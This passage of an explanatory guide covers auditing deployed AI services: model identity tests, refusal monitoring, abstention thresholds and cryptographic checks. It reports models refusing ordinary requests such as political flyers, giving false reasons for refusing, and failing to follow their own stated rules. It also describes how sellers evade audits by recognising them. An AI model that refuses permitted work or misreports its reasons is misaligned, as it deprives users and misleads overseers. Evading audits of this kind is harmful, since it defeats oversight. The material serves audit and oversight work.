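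Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues avoid this requirement by looking for inputs where the model's two most probable first tokens are nearly tied. When a model always picks its most probable token, most inputs produce the same first token every time. If two tokens are nearly tied, the output varies, and even a slight change to the model can break the tie. To find these inputs, the researchers send many random ones three times each and keep those that give more than one result. They later send them again and check whether the mix of results has changed. For most of the services tested, the search took fewer than 1,500 requests, and the method cost about a thirtieth as much as comparable ones.

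The invented office could run such a check from its own account with the developer. Neither method identifies the cause of an alarm, which could be a new model, new hardware or a software update, so the office should ask the developer what changed and rerun some of the calibration cases. A month without alarms would show that the model had probably stayed the same, but not that it was the promised model in the first place.

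### Why honest operators fail identity tests

Model Equality Testing assumes that the auditor can use the same prompt and settings for the reference model and the service. This is reasonable when a customer rents a model directly and chooses the prompt and settings. In a finished product such as the benefits adviser, the operator controls the system prompt and often the reasoning mode, which determines whether the model works through a problem before answering. If the office added two sentences about disputed residence status to the system prompt, the adviser's outputs would change even though the model had not.

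Lu and colleagues measured how often this leads to false accusations. They studied coding agents, products in which a language model reads, edits and runs code, and whose price usually depends on the model the seller claims to use. They ran Qwen3.5-27B, a model with public weights, in nine configurations that an honest seller might use, such as with reasoning on or off, with an added system prompt, or in an official lower-precision version. When they compared every service with the default configuration alone, audits based on their own evidence wrongly accused honest sellers 68.6% of the time. When they allowed for all nine configurations, the rate fell to 1.4%. For seven other models, the rate was between 5.6% and 86.8% with one configuration and at most 7.1% with all configurations.

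Collecting more data makes the problem worse. An honest service with reasoning switched off behaves differently from the default, so a larger sample makes the test more likely to detect a difference that is irrelevant to the model's identity. With four times as many tasks, the average false accusation rate against the default rose from 23.7% to 37.0% for the models with public weights.

A more tolerant test would not help either. Some honest configurations were further from the default than altered versions of the model, including one compressed to 4 bits. A test tolerant enough to accept every honest configuration caught only 26.3% of the substitutes, and none of the three altered versions closest to the original.

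### The list of authorised configurations

CertClaim, the method that Lu and colleagues propose, makes the permitted configurations part of the claim. The seller no longer claims only "this is Qwen3.5-27B" but "this is Qwen3.5-27B in one of these nine configurations". The audit has four steps:

1. List the authorised configurations, fixing the randomness settings, reasoning mode, system prompt and numerical precision of each.
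2. Run the genuine model in every configuration on fresh coding tasks and record how it behaves.
3. Give the service similar tasks, and record such things as the order in which it edits and tests code, how much it writes, and how it answers some separate questions.
4. Compare the service with each configuration, and reject the claim only if none of them fits.

The auditor can reject the seller's claim only by rejecting every configuration, which limits false accusations however much the configurations differ. If an honest seller uses configuration B, the auditor can falsely accuse the seller only by wrongly rejecting B. That happens at most 5% of the time, provided that the auditor collected the reference data for B under the same conditions as the audit.

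A single configuration must also explain all the evidence. In this invented example, each figure is a *p*-value, and a low one means a poor fit:

| Evidence | Configuration A: reasoning on | Configuration B: reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| How the service works through tasks | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| Answers to separate questions | 0.002 | 0.45 |
| Lowest value, doubled because there are two tests | 0.004 | 0.002 |

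CertClaim uses the bottom row, where both values are below 0.05, and rejects the claim. It requires one configuration to fit both kinds of evidence, because the service cannot have reasoning both on and off. If the auditor instead picked the best configuration for each kind of evidence separately, the fits would be 0.60 and 0.45, and the service would pass. In the experiments, CertClaim's rule rejected the claim in every audit where a seller ran a 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-27B in an authorised configuration, while the looser rule did so in two-thirds of them.

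The operator has an incentive to make the list of configurations long, because each extra one gives a substitute another chance to match. The auditor should accept only configurations that the operator can justify. A listed configuration may still be inaccurate. If the invented office may run its adviser with reasoning on or off, the auditor would need to test calibration in both modes, because the same model could be well calibrated in one and overconfident in the other.

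### How accurate CertClaim is

Lu and colleagues tested CertClaim in 18 settings, covering eight claimed models and 44 models in all. It distinguished substitutes from honest services with an average AUC of 0.992, while none of the six existing methods averaged above 0.77. CertClaim detected 97% of substitutes at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of honest services.

The paper calls the method valid in all 18 settings, but it counts a setting as valid if the lower end of the confidence interval for the false accusation rate is at or below 5%. The measured rate was sometimes above 5%. For one official lower-precision configuration of a Qwen coding model, CertClaim rejected 25% of honest audits, probably because the software running the model differed slightly between the reference runs and the audits. An auditor should therefore investigate a rejection before accusing anyone.

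CertClaim also misses some substitutes. It had trouble detecting a model blended with its predecessor, and no other method could reliably detect the closest blends either. When a seller sent about a quarter of its traffic to a substitute, one round of tasks caught between 71% and 100% of cases, depending on the model. Rarer routing is harder to catch. If a service sends a random 1% of requests to another model, 50 test requests will all miss it about 60% of the time.

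A seller that recognises an audit can give the auditor the genuine model and everyone else the substitute. In one experiment, researchers spent 35 minutes on eight processors training a smaller model to imitate Qwen3.5-27B, and answered the auditor's separate questions with the genuine model. One round of tasks then exposed the imitation in only 2.5% of audits, and four rounds exposed it in 35%. Realistic tasks make an audit harder to recognise. A simple text classifier that had seen ten earlier audits identified almost all the artificial tasks, but at most 1.1% of those taken from real software projects. Applications invented to test the benefits adviser should therefore look like the ones caseworkers enter every day.

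Lu and colleagues plan to release their code only when a journal or conference accepts the paper, so outsiders cannot yet easily repeat the results. CertClaim's evidence about coding has no direct equivalent in benefits advice, so an auditor would have to design and calibrate new measures. The list of configurations is easier to adopt because the office only has to write down which settings it allows.

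### The need for a trusted reference copy

All these identity tests compare the service with a reference, so their results are only as reliable as that reference. For a model with public weights, the auditor can download the original model. For a closed model, CertClaim uses the developer's own endpoint, which can expose a dishonest reseller but not a change the developer makes.

Even the paper's own references for closed models are uncertain. Lu and colleagues reached five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5.5, through a commercial gateway. They acknowledge that only the gateway's version or routing records could confirm which models answered. The results therefore show that CertClaim can distinguish the services behind different names, but not that each name was correct.

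The invented office rents its model directly from the developer, so comparing the service with the developer's endpoint would mean comparing it with itself. The auditor can instead save a large set of outputs during the audit and compare later outputs with them, which would detect a change made after the audit. To establish that the model was the promised one at the time of the audit, the auditor would need the developer's records or hardware attestation (a signed record, generated by the hardware, of the software it is running).

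### Claims about training data

The office may also repeat the developer's claims about the model's training data, such as that it has never trained on applicants' files. Identity tests offer limited help in checking these claims. Gao and colleagues could detect further training of a Llama model after a single pass through 1,000 programming examples, even when they tested it on Wikipedia passages, but their test could not have identified the new training data.

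| Evidence | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | The main kinds and sources of data that the developer declares | Whether one applicant's file was among them |
| Dataset manifest: a list of files with a digital fingerprint of each | Whether the developer lists a particular file, and whether a file has changed since | Whether the list is complete, or whether the model trained on those files |
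| Membership test: a statistical test of whether the model has seen a text | Sometimes, strong evidence that it has | That it has not |
| Proof of training: records that let an auditor repeat parts of the training | That the declared data and method produced a particular copy of the model | That this copy is the one in service |

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Under the Act's recitals, the summary should be broad in scope rather than technically detailed, for example by listing the main data collections. As adopted, the Act gave providers until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2025. The office might learn from a summary that the developer trains on customers' data, which would be a good reason to ask for the manifest.

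A membership test relies on models tending to assign higher probability to text they were trained on than to new text. A fair comparison is hard to choose. If an auditor compared old benefits guidance with guidance issued after the model's training ended, the model might assign the old guidance a higher probability simply because other training text discussed the same rules.

The auditor can avoid this problem by planting a text in advance. Suppose the auditor generates 100 random reference codes and enters one of them repeatedly in test applications. When the developer releases its next model, the auditor measures the probability the model assigns to each code, which requires the developer to supply token probabilities. If the developer did not train the model on the office's inputs, the planted code has only a 1% chance of ranking first. Ranking first would be strong evidence against the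 developer's claim. A lower rank would prove little, because a model can be trained on a text without memorising it.

Proof of training requires much more cooperation from the developer, who saves copies of the model at intervals during training and records the order of the data. An auditor then reruns a few randomly chosen stretches of the training to check whether each saved copy leads to the next. Differences between processors can change the results slightly, so the auditor must allow some tolerance, which could hide a small amount of undeclared data. This is still mostly a research proposal, and a benefits office would have little power to demand it. The office could more realistically ask for a contractual ban on training with its data, and plant codes in that data to help detect violations.

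### Records to request

*Test Before You Deploy* argues that organisations should manage model updates as they manage other software, where a customer tests each new version and decides when to adopt it. For an auditor to check that the office does this, the contract with the developer should provide for four records:

- **A version identifier on every answer.** It should name the exact release that answered, because a general name such as "deepseek-v4-flash" can point to different models over time. The office should add the version of its own settings and rules.
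- **A change log.** Each entry should give the date, what changed, who approved it and what share of requests it affected. It should include compression, routing and changes to the software that runs the model.
- **The authorised configurations.** The office should date the list and keep old editions, so that an auditor can tell which settings it allowed in November.
- **A preserved copy of the tested version.** It should include everything needed to run the adviser as it was during the audit, including the documents it consulted.

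The auditor can check the records against each other. If the monitoring raises an alarm on 12 November and the change log has no entry for that week, the auditor can ask the developer about the discrepancy. If the identifiers show two releases in the same afternoon, the auditor can calculate accuracy separately for each. But the developer reports the identifiers itself, so agreement among its own records is weaker evidence than agreement between those records and the office's monitoring.

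The preserved copy of the model will probably be the hardest to obtain. A developer is unlikely to hand over the weights of a closed model, but it could keep the old version available to the auditor for an agreed period. The auditor could then run disputed applications through the old and new versions to see whether an update had changed the advice. If the developer will not keep the old version for as long as applicants can appeal, the office should at least save the full input and output of every case, since nobody will be able to run that version again.

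## Auditing refusals made under a policy

Tests of calibration and citations cover only the cases that a system answers, so an operator could do well on both by having the system refuse difficult cases. Suppose the invented benefits office has now published its residence rule, which says that the adviser refuses to advise on an application only if the applicant's residence status is disputed, and that a specialist team decides those cases. An auditor would want to know whether the adviser also refuses other applications.

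### What an outsider sees

Refusals take several forms, and some don't look like refusals. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) reports most of the forms below. They were found with AI Watchman, a system that regularly asks language models to repeat Wikipedia pages and records when they don't.

| Form | Example | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
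| Open refusal | GPT-5 declines to repeat a page on ethnic stereotypes | Training, or a rule in the system prompt |
| Partial answer | GPT-5 offers the text without its graphic passages | The same, or a limit on length |
| Evasion | DeepSeek replaces a passage on Taiwan with the Chinese government's position | Training, or an instruction to change the subject |
| Filter block | Microsoft's Copilot shows a fixed line that it can't respond to this topic | A separate program that checks requests or answers |
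| Error message | DeepSeek returns the error "Content Exists Risk" | A filter, or a real fault |

The wording of a refusal is weak evidence of its cause. "I can't help with that" could come from the model's training, the operator's instructions or a filter. DeepSeek refused some correctly formed requests with an error message that labelled them as badly formed. An operator that logged only the label would count these refusals as technical faults.

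The reasons that models give for refusing are no more reliable. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested whether models would write protest flyers about political leaders. (The board reviews Meta's content decisions and is paid for by a trust that Meta funds.) Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five requests for a flyer about President Erdogan of Turkey, citing in one reply a rule that "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers about President Trump and all five about King Charles. In tests by Dai and colleagues, GPT-4.1 gave length as its reason for not repeating a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, but it repeated more than 380 longer pages.

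Models also seldom mention a policy when they do not comply. In tests by Li and colleagues, 70% of noncompliant replies gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited a policy and 1% cited a lack of ability. A filter blocked another 2% of all requests and returned an error, and the researchers excluded those from their analysis.

### How counting rules change the refusal rate

Dai and colleagues report refusal rates of 3.9% for GPT-4.1 and 1.2% for GPT-5, but most of the difference comes from refusals that cited the length of the text. These made up 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without them, the rates would be about 1.2% and 1.1%. Excluding them might be wrong, though, since the page on the Uyghurs suggests that length was sometimes an excuse. AI Watchman also doesn't count evasions, and GPT-5 often redacts or summarises a text where an older model would have refused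 openly. GPT-5's lower refusal rate therefore doesn't establish that users get more of what they ask for.

Other researchers define refusal differently. The Oversight Board counted a satirical poem as a refusal if it contained no criticism of its target. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) has a separate label, "partial refusal", for replies that comply but add a disclaimer or ethical reservations. Suppose a system receives 1,000 requests and gives 40 open refusals, 30 evasions, 20 partial answers and 10 filter errors. Its refusal rate could be from 4% to 10%, depending on which forms are counted, so the auditor should publish a count for each form.

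Many studies find refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but". *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) checked one such filter by hand and found that 63 of the 67 flagged replies were real refusals. In the other four, the phrase appeared in the middle of a substantive answer. This check covered only flagged replies, so it does not show how many refusals the filter missed. Phrase lists also go out of date. Dai and colleagues had to write an almost entirely new one for GPT-5. An auditor who relies on a list should have people read a random sample of the unflagged replies after every update.

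### Testing with matched requests

A refusal rate doesn't show whether a system follows its policy, because the requests may differ in many ways. Matched requests differ in only one. The auditor can proceed as follows:

1. Save a dated copy of the published policy and note which requests it should refuse.
2. Write pairs of requests that differ in one feature the policy treats as irrelevant.
3. Send them on several dates, in every language and through every interface that people use.
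4. Have two people label each reply without knowing which version produced it.
5. Compare the two replies in each pair.

Blind labelling is rarely perfect. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, the coder did not know which model had written each reply, but the text often revealed which nationality the request was about. The auditor can reduce this problem by masking names and countries before anyone reads the replies.

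For the invented benefits adviser, the auditor might write 500 pairs of applications in which nobody disputes the applicant's residence status. In version A the applicant was born abroad, and in version B in the country. The published rule gives no reason to treat them differently. The auditor counts every refusal, whatever message the caseworker sees, since the message might wrongly blame low confidence. Suppose these are the results:

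| | B refused | B answered |
|---|---|---|
| **A refused** | 60 | 30 |
| **A answered** | 10 | 400 |

In 460 pairs the adviser treated both versions alike, so those pairs are no evidence of a difference. If birthplace did not matter, the other 40 should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

(30 − 10)² ÷ (30 + 10) = 10

The adviser refused 18% of applicants born abroad and 14% of the others, a difference of four points (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 6.5). A difference this large would occur by chance in about 2 of 1,000 audits (*p* ≈ 0.002).

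Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. An auditor who ignored the pairs and compared 90 refusals in 500 with 70 in 500 would get a *p*-value of about 0.08 and might report no clear difference. The calculation assumes 500 different applications. Sending 100 pairs five times each would show how much the adviser's answers vary, but would not provide 500 independent comparisons.

The auditor would not know from this result what caused the difference. A filter might mistake a foreign birthplace for a residence dispute, or the model might have learned the association in training. The 60 pairs in which the adviser refused both versions are a separate problem, because the published rule does not allow those refusals either. The auditor would need the office's logs to explain them.

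The Oversight Board used a similar design on a larger scale. In March 2026 it sent ten models the same seven requests about leaders and institutions in ten places, five times each, and received 13,524 usable replies. Models refused 34% of requests for critical flyers and poems about places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia, and 14% of those about places that have no such laws or don't enforce them. They refused 41% of requests for an opinion in both groups. A program labelled the replies. Its labels matched those of human reviewers in 97% of a separate sample of 390 replies, each labelled by two people who saw neither the program's label nor each other's.

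The gap is real, but the board accepts that it cannot determine the cause. Replacing Chile with Thailand changes much more than the law on criticising leaders, and Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten even though it protects free speech. The board's figures for individual models are also inconsistent, so the combined figures are safer to rely on. According to the text, Gemini 3 Flash refused no flyers or poems, but in a table its refusal rate for Taiwan is 25%.

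The board also switched off the cloud providers' safety filters and sent its requests directly to the models, so it did not test what the public encounters. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) instead tested four chatbot products as consumers use them. An auditor of the benefits adviser should likewise test it through the caseworker's screen, because a filter might operate only there.

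### Detecting changes with AI Watchman

A policy can change the day after an audit, so AI Watchman repeats its test every two weeks. It prompts GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat each of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics, from gun policy to freedom of speech in China. It uses the same saved version of each page every time, so edits to Wikipedia cannot explain changes in the results. Every model's average refusal rate was below 4%, but DeepSeek refused to repeat about 31% of the pages on topics that are sensitive in China.

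The system also detected unannounced changes. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate for abortion rose from zero to 20%, while Texas legislators were debating and passing a bill on abortion medication. GPT-4.1's rate for abortion rose to 30% shortly afterwards.

These percentages represent very few pages. The rise to 20% for abortion came from two pages, and the change for Israel probably came from about four. GPT-4.1 refused 173 pages in some rounds but not in others, so the percentages for a few of the 421 topics could jump by chance.

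Dai and colleagues therefore sent some of the abortion pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It openly refused the page "Abortion" 88 times and evaded the request the other 12 times. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in earlier rounds. These results are good evidence that the refusals were not random errors. But Dai and colleagues had no sets of 100 runs from before the change, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

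Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals about abortion probably did increase, but they warn that the patterns they found could result from random variation or other system updates rather than a policy change. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, add that GPT-5's refusal rate returned to its earlier level a week later. Metaxa, who helped build AI Watchman, and Engler think such changes may reflect companies' internal decisions but accept that the data cannot prove it. A brief rise fits either a policy that OpenAI tried and withdrew or a faulty update.

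Dai and colleagues estimate that running every test weekly for a year would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 in model fees, and that repeating each request enough times to measure random variation could multiply this cost by 100. A cheaper plan is to repeat a small fixed set of requests many times in every round, and to add others when the results change. The fixed set would also provide the earlier measurements that the abortion test lacked.

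### Elections in ten languages

A filter may work in one language and fail in another. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, studied how chatbots handled questions about the 2024 European Parliament and American presidential elections. In manual tests in five languages, Google's Gemini blocked 98% of the questions and ChatGPT blocked very few.

The researchers tested Copilot automatically. They wrote 100 questions, translated them into nine other languages and asked each version twice, making 2,000 queries in all. For the European election, Copilot blocked 93% of the questions in English but only 23% in Greek. For the American election, it blocked 96% in English and 20% in German. An auditor who tested only in English would have thought the filter blocked almost all election questions.

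Twenty of the questions about each election were matched, differing in little except "EU" or "US". Across all ten languages, Copilot's blocking rates for the two elections differed by only two percentage points. In Dutch, it blocked 45% of the American versions and 25% of the European ones, a difference of about four questions in 20. Even if no pair differed in the opposite direction, an exact McNemar's test would give a *p*-value of about 0.13. But a separate test that changed keywords within ten questions found a gap in the same direction in Dutch, 74% against 39%, so the difference may well be real.

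Three months later, Stanusch and colleagues repeated the European questions by hand in four languages. Copilot's blocking rate had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish. It had become more consistent across languages by blocking much less in all of them. The researchers found this change by chance and regard it as a deterioration, because they want strict blocking of election questions until chatbots have other effective safeguards. Someone who values access to political information might welcome it. The same rates can support either view, so an auditor needs a published policy to compare them with.

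### Asking a model for its rules

Asking the model what it refuses would be much easier. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) tested whether the answer would be reliable. Mittal asked four models to describe their rules for 45 kinds of potentially harmful request, including any exceptions. A judge model classified each rule by whether it allowed exceptions. Mittal then sent the models test requests and calculated how often their behaviour matched the rules, using 47,496 observations.

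| Model | Consistency with its stated rules |
|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.800 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.545 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.294 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.245 |

Some of the mismatches were harmless. DeepSeek's stated policy was to always refuse religious proselytising, but it wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. Few people would object to that post. Mittal accepts that the questions may have led models to state stricter rules than they otherwise would have.

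The scores depend heavily on several choices:

- **Reworded requests.** These were 9,000 of the 11,874 requests sent to each model, and models refused them much less often. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the original harmful requests but only 23% of the reworded ones.
- **Missing rules.** o4-mini would not describe a usable rule for 13 of the 45 categories, and Mittal left those out of its score. A penalty for them lowers its score from 0.800 to 0.568, close to GPT-4.1's.
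- **Filter blocks.** Mittal counted a block by the cloud provider's filter as a refusal by the model, which may have made some models look more consistent than they were.
- **The judge.** DeepSeek-V3.1 classified the rules and settled unclear replies. The paper calls it external to the four models under test, although it is one of them. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with 156 of its 180 rule classifications, but did not recheck the unclear replies.

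All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. The study is still good evidence that an auditor cannot learn a system's rules by asking it.

A score of 1.0 would show that a model described itself correctly, but the operator's policy may include rules that the model doesn't know about. For example, the benefits office may enforce its residence rule with a filter that runs before the application reaches the model. The model would then have no information about the rule, and could truthfully report that it never refuses applicants who fail it. An auditor can use the model's description to decide which matched requests to write, but should compare the results with the office's published policy. An auditor with access to the internal policy can also compare the results with that, provided the office can prove that it was in force at the time.

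### Which rules can stay secret

As with system prompts, an operator can reasonably keep secret some details of a refusal policy that would help people evade it. But people need to know that a rule exists before they can object to it. The Oversight Board wants AI companies to tell users when a legal restriction, company policy or government request has affected an answer, and to identify it. This seems feasible, because in 2024 Meta began giving users similar reasons when it removed their posts, after the board recommended it. Google, Meta and X also publish information about governments' requests to remove content.

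The case for secrecy mostly concerns how a system detects forbidden requests, so it conflicts less than it seems to with the case for disclosure. An operator that also wants to hide which categories of request it refuses should have to explain to the auditor how someone could misuse that knowledge, and embarrassment is not a sufficient reason.

A published category can still be too vague to help. The auditor could give several people the policy and 50 sample applications and ask them which applications the adviser will refuse. If they do little better than chance, the office has not really disclosed its rule.

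The office could also publish how often it refuses, how many refusals people challenge, and how many it reverses. For an invented quarter with 12,000 applications, the figures might be:

| Reason for refusal | Refusals | Appeals | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed residence status | 240 | 60 | 9 |
| Filter for abusive language | 45 | 30 | 24 |

None of this would help anyone avoid a filter, but the office should merge any categories small enough to identify an applicant. The second row alone contradicts the published claim that the adviser refuses only disputed residence cases. It also suggests that the filter works badly, because the office reversed 80% of the refusals that people appealed. If those reversals were correct, at least 24 of the 45 refusals were mistakes.

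The office reversed only 15% of the appealed refusals in residence cases, but this doesn't show that the 180 unappealed refusals were right, because applicants who never learned of a refusal could not have appealed it. The auditor should have specialists review a random sample of the unappealed refusals, and should compare the published counts with the matched tests. If those tests show that the adviser refuses people born abroad more often, many of the 240 cases labeled "disputed" may not have involved a dispute.

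## Auditing abstentions blamed on uncertainty

The invented office also claims that its adviser abstains only when its confidence is below 60%. An auditor can search the logs for abstentions at higher confidence or with some other cause, but an adviser that passes this check could still be turning people away for a bad reason. If it reports 55% confidence in cases it would nearly always get right, each abstention follows the published rule, but the message "not confident enough to advise" is misleading. Testing the office's calibration claim would not reveal this problem, because that claim covers only recommendations made at about 90% confidence.

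### Thresholds and coverage

A system that abstains compares its confidence in each case with a threshold, and answers only if the confidence is high enough. The share of cases it answers is its coverage. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually makes the remaining answers more accurate. For 1,000 invented applications, the trade might look like this:

| Threshold | Answered (coverage) | Right | Accuracy on answered cases |
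|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 (100%) | 780 | 78% |
| 60% | 800 (80%) | 670 | 84% |
| 80% | 500 (50%) | 460 | 92% |

Chandrasekaran measured the same trade-off in the model that answers "yes", "no" or "to be determined". The model's score, averaged over the three answers, penalises both misses and false alarms. It rose from 0.825 on all cases to about 0.863 when the 10% of cases with the least confident answers were left out. *Trust but Verify* (2026) therefore judges such systems by their precision at a given level of coverage, the share of cases they answer. An operator that advertised 92% accuracy without stating its coverage could have reached that figure by abstaining on half of all applicants.

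Even together, the share of cases answered and the accuracy of those answers do not show who was turned away. Two offices that each answer 800 of 1,000 applications and get 670 right would publish identical figures, even if one declined 200 difficult applications from all kinds of applicants and the other declined 200 simple ones from people under 25.

Abstention can also favour some groups unintentionally. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports that raising the confidence threshold for answering increased average accuracy on all five image and text datasets tested. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, having the model answer only 50% of cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group, but from 77% to 95% for the next worst. On a set of photographs, the worst-served group's accuracy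 fell as the threshold rose, because the model was more often wrong about that group when it was more confident.

Some of these groups were not demographic. One was patients whose X-rays showed fluid around the lung but no chest tube. A model that had learned to look for the tube could miss these patients. When Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate on every group before any abstention, a higher threshold helped all the groups. That training requires group labels, which an operator may not have.

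### Testing the declined cases

To find out whether uncertainty was the real reason for the abstentions, the auditor needs to know what the adviser would have recommended:

1. Draw a random sample of the applications that received the low-confidence message.
2. Run the same version of the adviser on them with the threshold off, and record each recommendation and confidence figure.
3. Ask specialists to establish the correct answers without seeing either.
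4. Compare accuracy with stated confidence, overall and for each group.
5. Compare the share of applications declined in each group.

A rerun may not reproduce the original answer, so it is better if the office has logged the recommendation the adviser withheld. Chandrasekaran proposes recording the model version, the probability of each possible answer, the threshold and the final outcome for every decision. An auditor could then reconstruct an abstention from the log and use reruns to check the log's accuracy.

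Suppose the invented adviser declined 1,000 of 10,000 applications, and the auditor tests 200 of them. With the threshold off, 176 of the recommendations are right, or 88%. If the adviser had really had less than a 60% chance of being right in each case, the auditor would expect fewer than 120 correct recommendations, give or take about seven. The 95% confidence interval runs from 83% to 92%, so chance cannot explain the difference. The results by age show where the problem lies:

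| Applicants | Applications | Declined | Tested | Right with the threshold off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 2,000 | 800 (40%) | 160 | 153 (96%) |
| 25 and over | 8,000 | 200 (2.5%) | 40 | 23 (58%) |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 200 | 176 (88%) |

The adviser had good reason to be unsure about the older applicants but not about most of the younger ones, 40% of whom it declined.

The office could not fix this by displaying 88% wherever the adviser now reports less than 60%, because older applicants would then receive recommendations marked 88% that were right only 58% of the time. Rabanser (2025) explains in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that calibration alone cannot correct errors in how a model ranks cases by confidence. The office would have to find out why the adviser ranks easy applications from young people alongside hard ones from everyone else.

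A lender usually has no outcomes for the cases it declines. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it as pervasive wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) addresses it in cardiac arrest patients, where doctors' treatment decisions determine whose recovery can be observed. The study applies the usual measures to patients with known outcomes and relies on experts' judgement of what would have happened to the others. An auditor of a lender's abstentions could divide the cases the same way, but should report the two results separately because the experts' judgements are weaker evidence.

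### Miscalibration and intent

The 88% shows that the adviser's confidence was too low, but it doesn't show that anyone intended this. The office may have adjusted the confidence figures using past cases that included few young people, or a recent rule change may have made young people's applications simpler. The auditor would need the history of changes to the settings, the office's own test results and the staff's messages about them to investigate intent. If the office saw a table like the one above a year ago and did nothing, it has much more to explain than if it had never checked.

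An abstention rule may be unlawful even if nobody intended to discriminate. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines abstention under the United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010. The Act prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic, such as age or race, at a particular disadvantage. The organisation has a defence if the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues argue that an uncertainty threshold can cause this kind of disadvantage because it sends some people into a slower and less consistent process. They consider the case for indirect discrimination stronger when the disadvantage results from miscalibration that the operator could correct. Their two case studies, on credit and reoffending, are hypothetical, so a court might reach a different conclusion.

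They prefer a system that always shows its recommendation and adds a warning when it is uncertain. This would also suit an auditor, since the recommendation would be on record. It is less clear whether it would help applicants. Sargeant and colleagues cite evidence that most lenders' decisions to overrule a model are no better than random or favour people who are already advantaged.

### Confidential Guardian

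The test of declined cases works only if the operator lets an auditor run the model with the threshold off. An operator that regards its model as a trade secret may refuse, or supply figures the auditor cannot trace to the real model. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check the model's confidence without seeing the model.

A dishonest operator can lower a model's confidence for a chosen group without reducing its accuracy. For example, a lender could label certain applicants "uncertain" and send them through long reviews until they give up. Regulators would then see few outright rejections and have less reason to suspect discrimination.

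The check uses a reference set, a collection of cases with known correct answers, to measure calibration separately for each bin of predictions with similar confidence. Artificially low confidence shows up as a bin in which the model's accuracy is much higher than its stated confidence.

Rabanser and colleagues tested this on loan data, lowering a model's confidence for 2.16% of the 9,000 reference cases. An audit of accuracy would have missed the change, since accuracy only went from 91.7% to 91.8%. The expected calibration error, which averages the gaps over all bins, rose from 0.0094 to 0.0292. An auditor could still miss this, because the paper suggests that an overall error of 0.01 to 0.03 might be tolerable. The error in the affected bin was 0.1135, which is much harder to miss.

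Confidential Guardian passes a model only if every bin is within the tolerance. Chance alone can produce large gaps in small bins, so the auditor should allow a wider tolerance for those bins or collect more cases.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

The lender could still cheat by inventing the confidence figures or testing a different model. Two cryptographic tools prevent this. The first is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), a commitment must reveal nothing about its contents, and its owner must not be able to open it later to show something else. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that hidden information has a certain property without revealing anything else about it.

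The audit combines them as follows:

1. The lender commits to its model.
2. The auditor supplies the reference cases and their correct answers.
3. For each case, the lender proves that the committed model produced a particular recommendation and confidence figure, without revealing either.
4. The two sides add up the hidden figures in each bin.
5. The protocol reveals only whether every bin is within the tolerance.

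To stop the lender from changing a hidden number *x*, the protocol splits a check between the two sides. The lender holds *x* and a tag *M*, while the auditor holds two secret keys, *K* and Δ, such that:

*M* = *K* + Δ × *x*

If *x* is 3, *K* is 20 and Δ is 7, the tag is 41. To claim that *x* was 5, the lender would need the tag 55, which it cannot compute without Δ. The auditor has only the keys, so it learns nothing about *x*. Real protocols use numbers far too large to guess.

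Adding two tags also gives a valid tag for the sum of the two hidden numbers, so the two sides can total a bin without revealing any of the individual figures. Calibration error consists largely of such sums, which is one reason the researchers chose it.

The audit needs the calibration check to expose the manipulation, because a lender can prove that it ran its model correctly even if the model was manipulated. The lender could also pass the audit with one model and then use another. To prevent this, Luck and colleagues describe an arrangement in which each customer receives a proof that the decision came from the committed model.

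### Choosing the reference cases

Confidential Guardian cannot detect low confidence in a group that the reference set leaves out. The loan data contained about 194 affected cases, but a reference set of 500 would contain only about 11 of them. Detection became less reliable as Rabanser and colleagues removed more of these cases.

An auditor seldom knows in advance which group to include, but can look among recently declined applications, where any group with artificially low confidence should be common. The applications should date from after the operator committed to its model, because Luck and colleagues show that a certificate based on cases the provider already knew may not hold for new ones.

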